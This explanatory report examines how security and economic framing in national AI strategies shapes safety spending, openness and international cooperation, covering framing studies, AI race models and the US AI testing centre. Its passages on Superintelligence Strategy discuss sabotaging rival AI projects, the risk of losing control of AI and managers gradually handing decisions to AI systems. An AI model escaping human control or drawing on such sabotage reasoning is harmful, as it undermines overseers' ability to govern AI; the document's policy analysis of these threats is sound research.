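# How security and economic framing in national AI strategies affects safety spending, openness and cooperation

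## What security and economic framing mean, and how safety spending is counted

A national AI strategy is a document that sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence and how it plans to get it. By most accounts, Canada published the first one in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin looked for a strategy in each of 205 countries for *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), and found that there were 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 on the way. Most of these strategies present AI as a source of growth. Some also present it as a means of military advantage, or as a danger the public needs protection from.

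In policy research, a frame is the way a document defines an issue, which affects which goals, agencies and remedies seem to fit it. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, takes the idea from Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who describe a frame as a story about "what needs fixing and how it might be fixed". Economic framing treats AI mainly as a source of growth, jobs and exports, so an industry ministry is the natural agency and investment the natural remedy. Military-asset framing treats AI as a means of strategic advantage over rivals, which puts the defence ministry in charge. Protective security framing treats AI mainly as a source of danger, such as cyberattack, biological misuse or loss of human control, so the obvious remedies are testing and safeguards.

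Testing whether framing changes what governments do requires outcomes that an outsider can observe. The three used here are public spending on AI safety, openness, and cooperation with other states. Openness means what a government discloses about its tests of AI models and about AI incidents. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm, or acts outside its intended limits in a way that could have caused harm. Cooperation includes joint testing, shared standards and agreements on military use.

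### What the documents can show

A strategy is good evidence of what a government wants others to think its priorities are, but it is not usually binding. Faveri and Bhasin included only documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered the whole country. This rule is sensible, but it excludes much of what matters here, such as the Canadian defence department's AI strategy, which covers a single sector.

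Defence white papers fill part of that gap. A defence white paper is a government's public account of the threats it sees and the forces it plans to build. It shows how military planners think about AI, including whether they see it as a weapon, a vulnerability or both, but it leaves out secret programmes and rarely states how much will be spent on AI alone. A budget line is a sum of money that a legislature or ministry assigns to a named purpose for a set period. It shows that the legislature or ministry chose that purpose over other uses of the money, but not why, and AI work is often funded within a larger programme whose name does not reveal it.

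A government can publish an AI strategy without funding it. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, reviewed twenty African countries and found that over half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had backed it with budgets, laws or monitoring arrangements. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* treats each statement in a strategy as a signal, and checks whether the government meant to send it and whether other evidence supports it. A government that promises heavy spending on infrastructure may unintentionally reveal that its infrastructure is poor. Another may advertise AI for public services while intending to use it for war. Democracies in the sample often said they wanted AI to improve public services, but conditions in those countries often did not support the claim.

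A figure for Pentagon AI spending is ambiguous unless it is labelled as either potential contract value or money committed. Potential value is the amount the government would pay if it extended every contract as far as the terms allow. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), a study for the think tank Brookings, examined hundreds of US federal AI contracts. As TIME reported, the potential value of such contracts rose thirteenfold in the year to August 2023, from $355 million to $4.6 billion, with almost all of the increase coming from the Department of Defense. The sum the department had committed rose not quite threefold, from $190 million to $557 million. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* notes that most potential value still lies in contracts whose final cost depends on later orders or on the contractor's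 expenses.

### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out the theory. Someone with authority, such as a minister, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, which the theory calls the referent object. Traditionally, this was the state. An audience, such as the legislature or the public, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker has licence to take steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or suspending normal procedure.

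*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, stresses that speeches by credible elites succeed only if legislatures and publics tolerate the extraordinary response. It counts US export controls on semiconductors as a success in this sense. Success means only that the portrayal persuaded people, whether the danger is real, exaggerated or imaginary. Calling a policy "securitized" therefore does not imply that anyone made the danger up.

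Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the theory to American texts on AI. They borrowed a distinction from research on climate adaptation that splits the older idea of securitization in two and sets both halves against ordinary politics:

- *Threat-based security* describes direct harm to something whose survival is at stake, usually with an identifiable enemy. It calls for defence, and it justifies secrecy and exceptional powers.
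- *Risk-based security* describes conditions that could lead to harm later. It calls for better management and resilience, and it justifies precautions such as safety margins.
- *Ordinary politics* treats the issue as something to govern like any other, by trading one good against another.

If an AI model can help people design dangerous viruses, officials who frame it as a threat would worry that a named rival will use it, and might respond with a classified programme. Officials who frame it as a risk would require developers to test models for this ability and hold back any that come too close to having it. In ordinary politics, a committee would weigh the cost of those tests against the benefit of such models to medicine.

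The study covers 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). The researchers drew codes from the theory and added more after a first reading, for a total of thirty. They then counted how often each code applied and which codes appeared together. "Security" was the most common with 1,367 instances, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "control" with 659 and "militarization" with 575. "Regulation" had 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

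These totals are less informative than they look. "Security" ranks first, but it belongs to both the threat-based and the risk-based vocabulary, so its rank does not show which one prevails. The texts also vary greatly in length. One is a single-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, while others are long official reports that can each contribute hundreds of instances. The word pairings are more informative. "Regulation" occurred with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, whereas "militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times.

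Comparing documents by share of codes also avoids the length problem. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. In a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security, "militarization" made up 43.7%. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, contained no securitizing language.

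Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour the risk-based approach because they expect it to sustain cooperation for longer and to fit within existing regulation. In the long run, they would like AI to be handled entirely through ordinary politics. They acknowledge a drawback: constant talk of risk can spread a diffuse sense of insecurity and make it seem permanent. Their case for the risk-based approach rests on theory and worked examples, not on the study's word counts. They did not check whether the agencies that spoke of risk went on to spend more on safety or sign more agreements.

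### Two things called security

A government can call AI a security matter because it wants the technology for its armed forces, or because it fears what the technology might do to its own people. This difference matters more for budgets than the distinction between threat and risk, which does not quite capture it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a scheme for scoring American policy texts, scores the two concerns separately. "National security" covers adversaries' use of AI and American leadership in a global race, and a text earns points for export controls or for coordination with military allies. "Safety and security" covers protection of the public through testing, incident reporting, human oversight and outside audits. A text could score highly under the first heading and get nothing under the second. Cyber defence appears under both, which is reasonable because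 the same software patch protects against foreign armies and criminals.

There is reason to expect the two framings to push policy in opposite directions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they create a nearly irresistible case against regulation, because any rule that slows a company starts to seem helpful to the enemy. Companies have noticed this, and Amazon wrote in its 2025 submission on the US government's AI plan that technological dynamism and open markets served both economic and national security interests. Formal models of technology races give similar grounds for concern.

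Fear of the technology itself can have the opposite effect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that regards AI-assisted biological weapons as a national threat and therefore makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, which makes everyone else safer too. They also describe a case that fits neither side neatly. The United States might force its leading AI companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, purely to stop China from copying them. The same security measures would keep the weights from terrorists. Rivalry can lead to protective measures, so it is worth recording a measure separately from the reason a government gives for it.

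Economic and military framing can also overlap in a single purchase. Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes Israel's AI strategy as highly securitized and says its investments in military robotics and autonomous warfare serve both international trade and national security. Readers could not tell from the budget which purpose came first.

Translation adds a further difficulty, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security and a translator has to pick one. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near "safety" in official American, European and Chinese texts from 2023 to 2025. Their score compares how often two words appear within fifteen words of each other with how often they would by chance. Zero means as often as chance, and one means the words always appear together. The word most strongly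 associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517), "robustness" in the American texts (0.383) and "stability" in the Chinese texts (0.242). Guo and Zhang infer that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, and that this blocks coordination even when they want to coordinate.

That is a strong claim given the evidence. If a fifteen-word window moves along a text one word at a time, a word that occurs once appears in fifteen windows. In the American data, "robustness" and the runner-up, "reliability", each appear in exactly fifteen windows, so the American result may well rest on a single passage. By the same arithmetic, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts and "health" about 65 times in the European ones, which makes the European finding the best supported of the three. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts record an ideal of governance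 and that enforcement may differ.

### What studies of strategy texts have measured

Several research teams have sorted national strategies by content, and their results are the closest available guide to how each country frames AI. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) compares 34 countries on six attributes: data management, management of algorithms, AI governance, capacity building, target industries and public services. It places each country in a high, medium or low group for each attribute, based on which components the country's strategy mentions. The United States ranked high on all six attributes and Canada ranked low on all six. Belgium and the United Kingdom had identical profiles, as did France and Serbia.

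None of the 34 plans named defence as an industry to develop with AI, though some listed it among public services. Denford and colleagues found this odd, given that the Pentagon accounted for about 85% of US federal AI spending in 2022. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, a later Brookings count, puts the Pentagon's 2022 share at 76% of potential contract value, rising to 95% in the 2024 count. By either 2022 figure, someone who read only the American strategy would not have learned that most of the money went to the Pentagon.

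In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, 2026), Antoine and Chalmers did something similar on a larger scale, scoring the latest strategies of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The strategies fell into four clusters that do not match the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States shares a cluster with Britain and Australia, but also with Bangladesh, Brazil, Italy and Sweden. France and Germany are in a cluster with Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia that leans towards ethics and regulation. China's cluster includes India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore. The strategies in a small fourth cluster, which includes Finland and the United Arab Emirates, cover all the themes only lightly.

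None of the eight themes is security or defence, so the clusters cannot show whether countries such as China, India and Japan take the same approach to security. A country's placement also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan for the United States, and they note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have placed the country elsewhere on the map.

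Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national AI strategies and three regional ones and recorded which goals, approaches and principles each contained. Becoming an AI leader was a goal in 59 of the 74, human rights in 23 and national security in only 15. Support for research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. The national security count is low partly because they excluded defence strategies, as they suggest themselves. They also had to drop eleven strategies that were not in English. Still, economic framing is plainly the default in AI strategies that cover a whole nation.

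Ulnicane's earlier study helps explain why a single label rarely fits a country. She read 49 policy documents from the European Union and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies and think tanks. She looked for two frames, technology as a source of growth and competitiveness and technology as a way to solve problems such as disease and climate change. She found both, often side by side, but hardly any discussion of whether the two goals could conflict. Many documents treated regulation as a threat to competitiveness, while the European Commission presented its ethical and legal rules as an advantage. These texts combine several frames, and over time the emphasis changes more often than the set of frames does.

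None of these studies measured safety spending or tested whether a frame predicted any kind of spending. Denford and colleagues compared their clusters with the Global AI Index, a country ranking that draws partly on governments' spending commitments, but the index mixes these with many other indicators. Ulnicane leaves the question of how rhetoric turns into action to later research. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, comes closer because she coded 25 strategies on eight dimensions, including public investment and funding mechanisms. Her coding covers what governments wrote about funding, and researchers would still have to match the strategies with contract records and departmental accounts to find out what governments later paid.

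### Three counts of safety spending

Joining them requires a decision about what counts as safety. No standard definition exists, and a government can make its total look large or small by moving the boundary. Three counts cover the reasonable choices:

- The *narrow count* is public money for research and testing on how AI models behave and fail. The core work of an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, belongs here.
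- The *middle count* adds defences against misuse of AI, such as cyber and biological defence.
- The *broad count* adds military testing and assurance, which is the work of checking that an AI system in a weapon or a command post does what its operators expect.

Even the broad count excludes most military AI. It includes testing whether a drone can tell a tank from a bus, but not buying the drone. The 2026 Brookings count found 1,319 Pentagon AI contracts, but that total doesn't show how many paid for testing. The broad count also excludes private money, however large the sum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include AI resilience, which is far larger than most government programmes.

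One institution's spending can fall under more than one count. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of AI models clearly belong in the narrow count. But according to the same report, the institute also awarded seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects that safeguard societal systems, and those grants fit the middle count better.

The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a government shifts from protective language to talk of military advantage, and its budget changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

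| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research and testing on model behaviour | 50 | 40 |
| Defence against misuse | 30 | 50 |
| Military testing and assurance | 20 | 60 |
| **Narrow count** | **50** | **40** |
| **Middle count** | **80** | **90** |
| **Broad count** | **100** | **150** |

Safety spending fell by a fifth on the narrow count but rose by half on the broad one, so a critic and a minister could each quote a true figure and reach opposite verdicts on the new policy. A claim that some framing "raised safety spending" therefore means little unless the reader knows which count was used.

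### Why cause is hard to establish

Even when the count of safety spending is settled, a change in spending that follows a change in a government's language may not have been caused by it. A new leader picks both the language and the budget, so the two can change together even if neither affects the other. A serious incident can also frighten officials into adopting new vocabulary and new spending in the same month. The prospect of funding can also produce the framing, because an agency that wants money has a strong reason to describe its work in whatever terms treasury officials currently favor.

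It is hard to tell from the American texts what determines the framing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found threat-based language mostly in documents from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based language more often under Joe Biden. They also found that security bodies speak of threats and civilian departments of risks. Their main comparison is between the 2019 commission report and the 2023 executive order, which were written under different presidents and by different types of institution. In the four years between the two documents, ChatGPT also appeared and AI changed a great deal. Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies reads more like the risk-based texts, which suggests that the president alone doesn't explain the difference. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly call the evidence on this point inconclusive.

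Comparisons between countries are weak evidence that framing affects spending, since countries such as China and Canada differ in nearly everything that could affect a budget. Changes within one country are better evidence, because its constitution, wealth and alliances mostly stay the same while the wording changes. Timing helps a little. If spending changed before the wording did, the wording cannot be the cause, but a spending change that comes afterwards is harder to interpret because budgets take a year or more to pass. Comparing cuts with the wider budget also helps. If an institute loses a tenth of its funds in a year when its parent department also loses a tenth, the cause is probably austerity rather than the new strategy's framing. Where one government describes AI as a danger in its civilian agencies and as an asset in its defence ministry, comparing the two keeps the leader constant,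 although the institutions still differ.

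## Why a security framing might weaken or strengthen safety work

Calling AI a security matter could lead officials to see every safety test as a delay that helps a rival. It could also persuade them to spend money on reducing dangers that an industry ministry would ignore. A mathematical version of the argument about rivals shows the conditions that must hold for rivalry to make AI more dangerous.

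### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams, which could be companies or states, to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. That team's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

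A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds its rival winning. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by d. When the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Its AI would then work slightly less than s − d of the time, so that is roughly its expected payoff. If it does not undercut, the leader wins and the follower can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

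s − d ≤ (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it can expect a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win. With enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%, although the technology and the lead are the same.

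Military-asset framing plausibly raises enmity (e), since it presents a rival's success as a defeat. Protective framing can lower it by making a disaster seem worse, because e in this model is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. If a government comes to believe that a disaster would be twice as bad as it had thought, e halves, even if the government dislikes its rival as much as before. In the example, halving e from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to 1. But the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety, so a change of mind in the leading country alone would not help. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity and do not discuss framing, but all this follows from their set-up.

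The model also implies that openness about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, because teams that know more about capabilities take more risks. For two fully hostile teams with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the formulas give a disaster risk of one half if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds more mixed effects. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure, or that they are close and drop their precautions. Overall, the paper finds public information less risky than private information, unless the race is so decisive that a small lead almost guarantees victory. Both results concern knowledge of capabilities, and a government could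 publish how an AI model failed its safety tests without revealing how close its scientists are to the next one.

### Does the winner take everything, and does safety cost speed?

The race model's conclusions depend on its assumption that there is a single winner. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first state to build human-level AI gains decisive dominance and effectively ends the other's sovereignty. Under that assumption, rivals race however large the shared catastrophe might be. By contrast, in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms advance towards a rising safety threshold, and a high enough risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing.

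In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri doubts that any lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity at the time. This is decent evidence that rivals can catch up, but it is old for this field, and users' votes are a poor guide to military value. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI came to do AI research. The single-winner assumption is therefore doubtful, but nobody has refuted it.

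The other assumption is that each increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. Abiri collects cases of rules that made things faster. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut average authorisation time by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and later. These examples show that a well-run review is faster than a badly run one, but not that a review is faster than no review, and Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. A better objection is that some precautions are needed for a system to work at all. An AI model that ignores its instructions is both unsafe and useless, so fixing this improves both safety and capability.

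Safety work can also speed up deployment. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, 2022) models two states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Making a dangerous version somewhat safer lowers the risk of using it, but also makes states more willing to use it. This second effect, called risk compensation, can cancel or outweigh the benefit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, summarizes the finding as safety investment increasing risk by encouraging faster deployment of less mature systems. The effect arises when the competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, a condition the summary omits. A state that spends more on safety may therefore not be reducing the danger.

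Experiments on how people behave in such races are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. Players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor was whether the opponent had just chosen the unsafe option.

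The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker than the title suggests. Being ahead made players less likely to choose the unsafe option, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers also looked for it only after their original predictions had failed. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a real AI disaster would hurt bystanders too. Still, imitation of a rival's carelessness is what one would expect from the arms-race argument.

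### How security language could weaken safety work

In the race model, officials know what they are giving up when they cut safety. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that security language stops officials from weighing that loss, because it turns choices with several defensible answers into "binary questions of national survival". OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that state-level AI rules could hurt American competitiveness and undermine national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, partly on the same grounds.

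Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if a temporary lead can become a lasting one, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He doubts all three. His account of how the language works is convincing, but it relies on speeches and company submissions, and companies that dislike a rule will use whichever argument officials currently find persuasive. His Chinese evidence is also mixed, since race language there has not always led to light regulation. Xi Jinping has talked of occupying the high ground in AI, yet Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment.

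In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) focus on what happens to safety standards. In engineering, a "risk threshold" is the level of risk above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that the upper limit for nuclear power should match the risks of everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should estimate the risks and democratic institutions should decide how much to accept.

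No such decision exists for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have set their own thresholds instead, using the race with China as an excuse. They particularly object to borrowed terms. In older industries, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies use the phrase for broad claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying how likely failure is. An official who knows the older meaning could approve a system because the name is reassuring. Outsiders would struggle to notice the mistake, because companies keep their development secret and armed forces classify how they use AI.

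The complaint about vocabulary is fair. The claim that the arms race has lowered thresholds is harder to establish, because AI never had an agreed threshold to lower. Khlaaf and Myers West have to compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, and they do not measure how AI policy has changed over time. Their best historical example even suggests the opposite, because Starr and others developed strict nuclear risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union.

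### How security institutions could strengthen it

The simplest reason to expect a security framing to help safety work is that it could bring in more money. Most US federal AI contracting already goes through the Pentagon, and a small share of a defence budget could fund a civilian testing institute many times over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. But that money went on building a bomb, and a legislature that funds AI as a weapon does not necessarily fund research on how AI fails. The argument therefore holds only if security agencies have some reason to want safety.

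A security framing might strengthen safety work because security institutions plan for disasters that will probably never happen. An industry ministry can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-thousand event, but a ministry responsible for nuclear war or pandemics cannot. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that physicists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI policy to stay near Compton's figure. But rivalry can override this caution, and they expect that officials in an AI race might accept a risk above 10% of losing control of the technology if the alternative was falling behind.

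Armed forces also need weapons that work. The US military's system-safety standard calls for engineers to eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the rest. Testing includes laboratory work, war games and live exercises. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse governments of abandoning this tradition in the case of AI, but it also gives defence ministries an existing standard to enforce. This kind of testing belongs only in the broad count of safety spending, because a missile that reliably hits its target still harms the people it is aimed at.

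Security rules may also be quicker to introduce. In a commentary for the think tank ORF Middle East, Siddharth Yadav notes that governments can act on AI security by enforcing cybersecurity and data protection rules they already have. Safety rules can take years of consultation, as the EU's AI Act did.

*Superintelligence Strategy* goes furthest in using security as a reason for restraint. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to dominance in AI would threaten its rivals whether or not it kept control of the technology, so those rivals would sabotage the project. They could tamper with a training run, attack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb it. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from rushing for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured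 AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It gives the follower the option of stopping the leader, whereas in the race model the follower had to either cut its own safety or let the leader win.

Fear of sabotage also gives states a reason to let others inspect their data centres, since a rival might otherwise attack one that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect sites and report only whether they comply, without revealing secrets. They also want all major powers to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and they reject a hands-off policy that would not require companies to test whether their models could help someone make weapons. Such restraint has some precedent, as one work in Hatz's review argues that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers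 were vulnerable to each other.

The proposal's weak point is the standoff, which requires each side to judge correctly how close the other is to dominance and to sabotage a project without starting a war. A government that thinks it can hide its work would still be tempted to race. The proposal would also send much of the new money to spies, hackers and chip tracking, and most of that money would not count as safety spending even under the broad definition.

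### The hazards of economic framing

Governments can neglect safety for economic reasons even when they don't see a foreign threat. British ministers delayed a planned AI bill amid worries that strict rules would put off investors. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, European leaders announced more investment and lighter burdens for developers. If a strategy's goal is growth, officials will want proof that a safety rule's benefits justify its economic costs.

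Companies can race each other too. A firm probably minds losing customers less than a government minds losing a war, which should make enmity lower in the race model, but there are usually more firms than states in a race. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, Armstrong and colleagues find that each chooses safety of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and µ is the top of the range of possible capabilities. A race among many firms can therefore be as dangerous as a race between two hostile states. With µ at 1, two states with enmity of 1 choose safety of 0.5, and so do five firms with enmity of 0.4.

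Hendrycks and colleagues describe a slower process in which firms that refuse to hand decisions to AI fall behind those that do, so managers give up control one reasonable step at a time. Commercial pressure can also increase safety if courts make firms pay for harm or customers insist on reliable products, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety.

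Most countries may be wrong to see AI as a race. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (July 2026), an essay from the Bennett School, Cambridge University's public policy school, calls the arms-race metaphor "actively harmful" to middle powers, meaning OECD and middle-income countries other than the United States and China. It argues that governments have mistaken a fight for market share among a few American and Chinese companies for a contest between nations. Middle powers then think they must pick a side, when they would do better to find out where they depend on foreign chips, energy equipment and software. The essay recommends strong competition policy and public purchasing that builds up domestic firms. It criticises Britain for choosing AI as a growth sector while signalling that it would go easier on the dominant technology companies.

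This is good advice about dependence, and a country that follows it may find it easier to work with both great powers. But it is not an argument for safety spending, because a middle power could adopt all the measures without testing any models, and none of them would appear in any of the three counts.

### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Safety spending | Openness | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
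| Rivalry weakens safety work | Narrow count stagnates or falls while military AI grows | Less public information about tests and incidents | Vague, non-binding statements with rivals |
| Security institutions strengthen it | Middle and broad counts rise, and perhaps the narrow count too | More sharing with allies or inspectors, but little with the public | Specific bargains with rivals over shared dangers |
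| Economic framing weakens it | All counts stay small beside industrial subsidies | Companies decide what to publish and protect trade secrets | Common standards that help trade, but few limits on products |

Both arguments about security imply that the public will learn less, so a government publishing less after changing its language does not help to decide between them. A rise in the broad count alone does not help much either, because even a reckless military has to test its weapons. The narrow count is more informative. If a government adopts military language and then pays for more research on how models fail, that would be evidence against the argument that rivalry weakens safety. If research funding shrinks while the defence budget grows, that would be evidence against the argument that security institutions protect safety. Agreements between rivals are a similar test, because inspections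 or binding limits would be hard to explain if security framing only ever led to a race.

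## United States: the civilian AI testing centre

The United States has one civilian body whose main job is to test advanced AI models. Joe Biden's administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Donald Trump's administration has renamed it twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has always belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate companies, so the centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

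The centre kept the same parent agency and continued to rely on voluntary testing each time its name changed. This makes it one of the better cases for studying whether a government's language affects its spending and openness.

### What each administration asked of the centre

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 described AI as a technology of great promise and serious danger, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute two days later. The Commerce Department initially wanted it to help write standards for testing models, develop ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers somewhere to study AI's risks, including harms it was already causing. This was a protective security framing that covered a wide range of harms to the public.

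In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI that framed it as both a military asset and a danger to guard against. He wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the government to find dangerous abilities in models before the public could use them. He made the institute the government's main contact with companies for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to begin testing at least two unreleased models. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could carry out malicious acts on its own. He assigned secret cyber tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. The split between open civilian testing and secret testing therefore existed before Trump returned to office.

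Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute in June 2025. He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), and in the same statement promised that commercial AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". The department kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It added assessments of foreign AI systems and asked the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

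The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, describes AI as a contest for global dominance. The plan nevertheless expanded CAISI's testing work. The centre was to evaluate the most advanced American models for national security risks, look for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones, and check how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party positions. The White House also called for research on how to understand and control AI models, and told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk guidance.

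The dangers on the centre's list changed much less than the language used to describe them. Cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons were on the list in 2024 and remained in the 2026 budget request. The centre dropped social harms and added Chinese models. In 2025, officials could keep testing for catastrophic misuse by calling it national security, but people who worked on discrimination could not justify their work that way.

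In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of racing China without guardrails. It was less of a change for the centre, which had signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

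The centre's third name, CAISSI, is a poor guide to what it does. The name presumably comes from an order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

### The money

Congress gave the institute little money under Biden and has given it about the same under Trump. The spending agreement for fiscal 2024 allowed up to $10 million to set the institute up. For fiscal 2026, according to the agreement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million to expand it through CAISI. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given the centre less.

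NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, sent to Congress in April 2026, requests an extra $16 million and 34 new posts for the centre. The first justification is economic: the money would speed up innovation and help secure "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The next sentence is about testing commercial AI for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and about analysing Chinese models.

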